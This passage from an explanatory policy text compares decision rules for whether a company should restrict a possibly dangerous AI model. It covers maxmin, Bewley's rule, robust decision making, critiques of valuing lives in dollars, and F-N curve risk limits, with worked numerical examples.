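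Gardiner's conditions answer Sunstein's charge that precaution leads to paralysis, but many AI models don't meet them. One condition is that people care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and a patient waiting for a new drug cares a great deal about those gains. Deciding which threats are realistic also takes a rough judgment of probability, as break-even analysis does. The case for precaution is clearer when one error is reversible and the other isn't, as when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights.

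Cost-effectiveness can also take the form of a budget. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator in the model makes a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, without putting a price on it, while keeping to a cap on the services that customers lose and a deadline for each new capability.

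In the baseline version, the lab takes computing power from customers early on and spends it on safety research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, this lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. People who disagree about whether the danger is 25% or 75% could therefore support the same plan. They would still have to agree on a cap on how much computing power the lab takes from customers, and a regulator that refuses to raise that cap has decided that the extra safety isn't worth the lost services.

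### Using a range of probabilities

An analyst can use every value of p that some credible expert defends, instead of picking a single value or using no probabilities at all. Suppose those values run from 1% to 6%. On average, restriction loses money at 1% and saves money at 6%, so the company needs a rule for deciding when experts disagree.

Under the cautious rule in Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), a decision-maker judges each choice by its average result at the least favourable probability. For a dangerous model, that is the top of the range, 6%. At that probability, restricting the model averts an average of $1.6 billion in harm and costs $1 billion, so the company restricts it.

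Truman Bewley's work on decisions under uncertainty supports a different rule, which is to keep the status quo unless a change is better under every probability in the range. In this example the range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so the status quo stays. The model is therefore released without restrictions if companies can normally release models, but not if they normally need permission. When experts disagree, who has the burden of proof can matter more than any of the dollar figures.

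### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Most analysis starts by agreeing on assumptions and then finds the best choice. They start from the possible choices and look for the assumptions under which each one fails:

1. The analyst lists the options and the uncertain inputs, with wide ranges.
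2. A computer works out the result of each option for many combinations of inputs, often thousands.
3. The analyst looks for what the bad results of each option have in common.
4. The decision makers change the options to fix those weaknesses and repeat the process. Only then do they discuss how plausible the remaining bad cases are.

A small version of this can be worked out by hand. Suppose the company can also use filters that cost $0.1 billion and avert half as much harm as full restriction. The next table shows which option is cheapest on average for each of nine combinations of inputs. The values of B come from the previous section and are for full restriction.

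| Probability that the model is dangerous | B is $2.2 billion | B is $26 billion | B is $105 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No restriction | Filters | Filters |
| 5% | No restriction | Filters | Full restriction |
| 30% | Filters | Full restriction | Full restriction |

When the danger is small, filters waste less than $0.1 billion, while full restriction wastes up to $1 billion in the mildest cases. Filters become the worse choice when p × B is more than $1.8 billion, and in the worst of the nine cases they leave society about $15 billion worse off than full restriction would. A plan that changes with the evidence would be a natural improvement. With B at $26 billion, the company would launch with filters and restrict the model fully if p rose above about 7%.

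Such a plan needs indicators that people can monitor as risks change. Jackson and colleagues, in their work on cyber thresholds, propose measurable ones and work through AI-assisted phishing as an example. In a paper for RAND, Brian Jackson argues for measures that would help in many possible futures. Stronger biosecurity, for example, also protects people from natural diseases, so it is useful even if AI never adds to the biological danger.

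Robust decision making also involves hidden judgments, such as which cases to include. Filters are the cheapest choice in four of the nine cases, but that doesn't give them a four in nine chance of being the right choice. Adding another row for a p of 0.1% would make "no restriction" look better without any new evidence. The method is more useful for designing a better option than for choosing between two fixed ones.

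The next table applies the rules to the base case, with p somewhere between 1% and 6%. In the middle column, the company can only restrict the model fully or not at all.

| Rule | Without filters | With filters available |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost at the midpoint, 3.5% | No restriction | Filters |
| Minimax regret with no probabilities | Full restriction | Full restriction |
| Minimax regret within the range | No restriction | Filters |
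| Manski's mixture within the range | Restrict about 43% of access | Filters |
| Maximin, if the worst case is a dangerous model | Full restriction | Full restriction |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | Full restriction | Filters |
| Bewley's rule | Keep the status quo | Filters |

If filters are not an option, the choice of decision rule matters as much as the evidence. Adding filters as an option makes every rule that uses the range give the same answer, because filters have the lowest average cost at every probability between 1% and 6%. A company whose advisers cannot agree on a rule might therefore do better to look for a cheaper safeguard.

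### Should deaths have a price at all?

All of these calculations put deaths and lost revenue on the same scale. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reject this in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), an attack on cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy. They make three objections that apply to AI.

Critics see false precision in the results. Many harms have no market price, so analysts either invent one or leave the harm out, and readers can't tell which from a table of dollar figures. In the base case, B is $26 billion on one reading of Righetti's model, but it could be more than 20 times higher or 10 times lower. A company that reported a threshold of "3.8%" to its board would give a very misleading idea of how precisely the threshold is known.

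Some critics think that life and money are incommensurable, so no exchange rate between them captures what matters about each. Even if people accept small risks to themselves for money, it doesn't follow that a company may impose those risks on strangers as long as its customers gain more than $8.75 million per death. Most people would see a moral difference between a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay and a family killed by a product that other people find useful.

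Their objection about fairness is that a total can be positive even if all the benefits go to rich people and all the deaths are among the poor. Adjusting the VSL for income makes this worse.

In *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005), Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey also tested the method on decisions that most people now consider successes. They conclude that removing lead from petrol, protecting the Grand Canyon from dams, and strictly limiting workers' exposure to the carcinogen vinyl chloride would probably have failed a cost-benefit analysis done at the time. The three cases can't show how often the method fails, because the critics chose them. They do show how it can fail, since some of the most important benefits were unknown or unpriced when the government had to act.

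The usual reply is that a company's decision implies a price even if its documents don't name one. If p is 2%, restriction in the base case costs $16.7 million per expected death averted, which is the break-even VSL from the previous section. In choosing whether to release or restrict the model, the company is deciding whether averting an expected death is worth paying that much.

Hidden prices also tend to be inconsistent. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money from expensive life-saving measures to cheap ones. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that governments never adopted many of the wasteful measures in such studies, so there was less money to move than the estimate implies.

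Critics can also accept that every decision implies a price but deny that the price should determine the decision. A jury that awards damages for a death doesn't commit the country to buying and selling lives at that rate. This is a fair point about who should decide and what else they should consider, but it doesn't help a company choose between a 2% and a 20% standard of evidence. Critics who prefer strict protection would also need to limit it once the protection itself caused deaths.

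Putting a price on catastrophic harm can strengthen protection, though critics often expect it to do the opposite. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can make the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters without relying on longtermism, the view that the distant future should dominate today's decisions. They say a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument as its guide because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Pricing only present lives supports more prevention while limiting those sacrifices.

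The fairness objection is harder to answer with a better price. An analyst can report who bears each cost next to the total, or use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. But choosing a VSL can't settle the political question of whether people who never agreed to a risk should be able to veto it.

### Limits in deaths instead of dollars

A regulator could limit the expected number of deaths a model adds instead of using the VSL. If the limit is 100 a year and a dangerous model would add 12,000, the company must restrict the model once p, the probability that it is dangerous, exceeds 100/12,000, or about 0.8%. This rule is simple, and it doesn't let a developer use revenue to justify exceeding the limit.

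A fixed limit on risk still implies a price per death averted. When the risk is exactly at the limit, a half-year restriction that prevents half of the harm averts 25 deaths for $1 billion, or $40 million each. If a $50 million filter would work just as well, the same limit implies $2 million per death. A fixed limit therefore demands too much when safeguards are expensive and too little when they are cheap. British safety law addresses the second problem by requiring companies to keep reducing risks until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so they must again compare costs with deaths.

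An average also doesn't show how large each disaster is. An attack that kills 10,000 people once a century and accidents that kill 100 people every year both average 100 deaths a year. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites distinguish such cases with a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the curve gives the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a site fails if its curve crosses that line anywhere.

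In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 10,000 people would have to be less likely than 1 in a million per year.

Righetti's estimate for an epidemic of at least that size is 1.05% a year with AI help, about 10,000 times the limit. But even the 0.15% estimate without AI is 1,500 times the limit, so a regulator can't just apply the same limit to AI. Britain's limit is for one site with known neighbours, while Righetti's figures cover everyone in the world who might attempt an attack. A regulator would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable from AI as a whole, and then how much of that risk one model may contribute.

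F-N curves suit laws such as California's SB 53 better than an average does, because those laws concern single incidents. With them, the regulator also doesn't have to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But the tiny probability is still just as hard to estimate, and the data is thinnest for the largest disasters, at the right-hand end of the curve. Anterola and colleagues set their proposed biological threshold in casualties rather than dollars, which removes one disputed number but not the harder ones.

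AI has no such agreed limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists agreed risk thresholds among the research needs that cut across every area it covers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which Cold War risk analyses established limits that engineers still use, and calls for democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. Even if more research narrows the range of probability estimates, a country would still have to decide how many deaths to accept.

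Koessler and colleagues advise letting risk estimates inform capability thresholds without deciding them, which is a workable compromise until someone sets a limit. A company could use a model like Righetti's once a year to choose which ability should trigger safeguards, such as the ability to raise the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. It could use the range of cost ratios to choose a standard of evidence, for example by requiring safeguards for any model unless tests show less than a 5% chance that it has that ability. Testers would then compare each new model with those two fixed standards, and wouldn't need to recalculate the price of an epidemic in the week before a launch, when the company has the most to gain from a low estimate.
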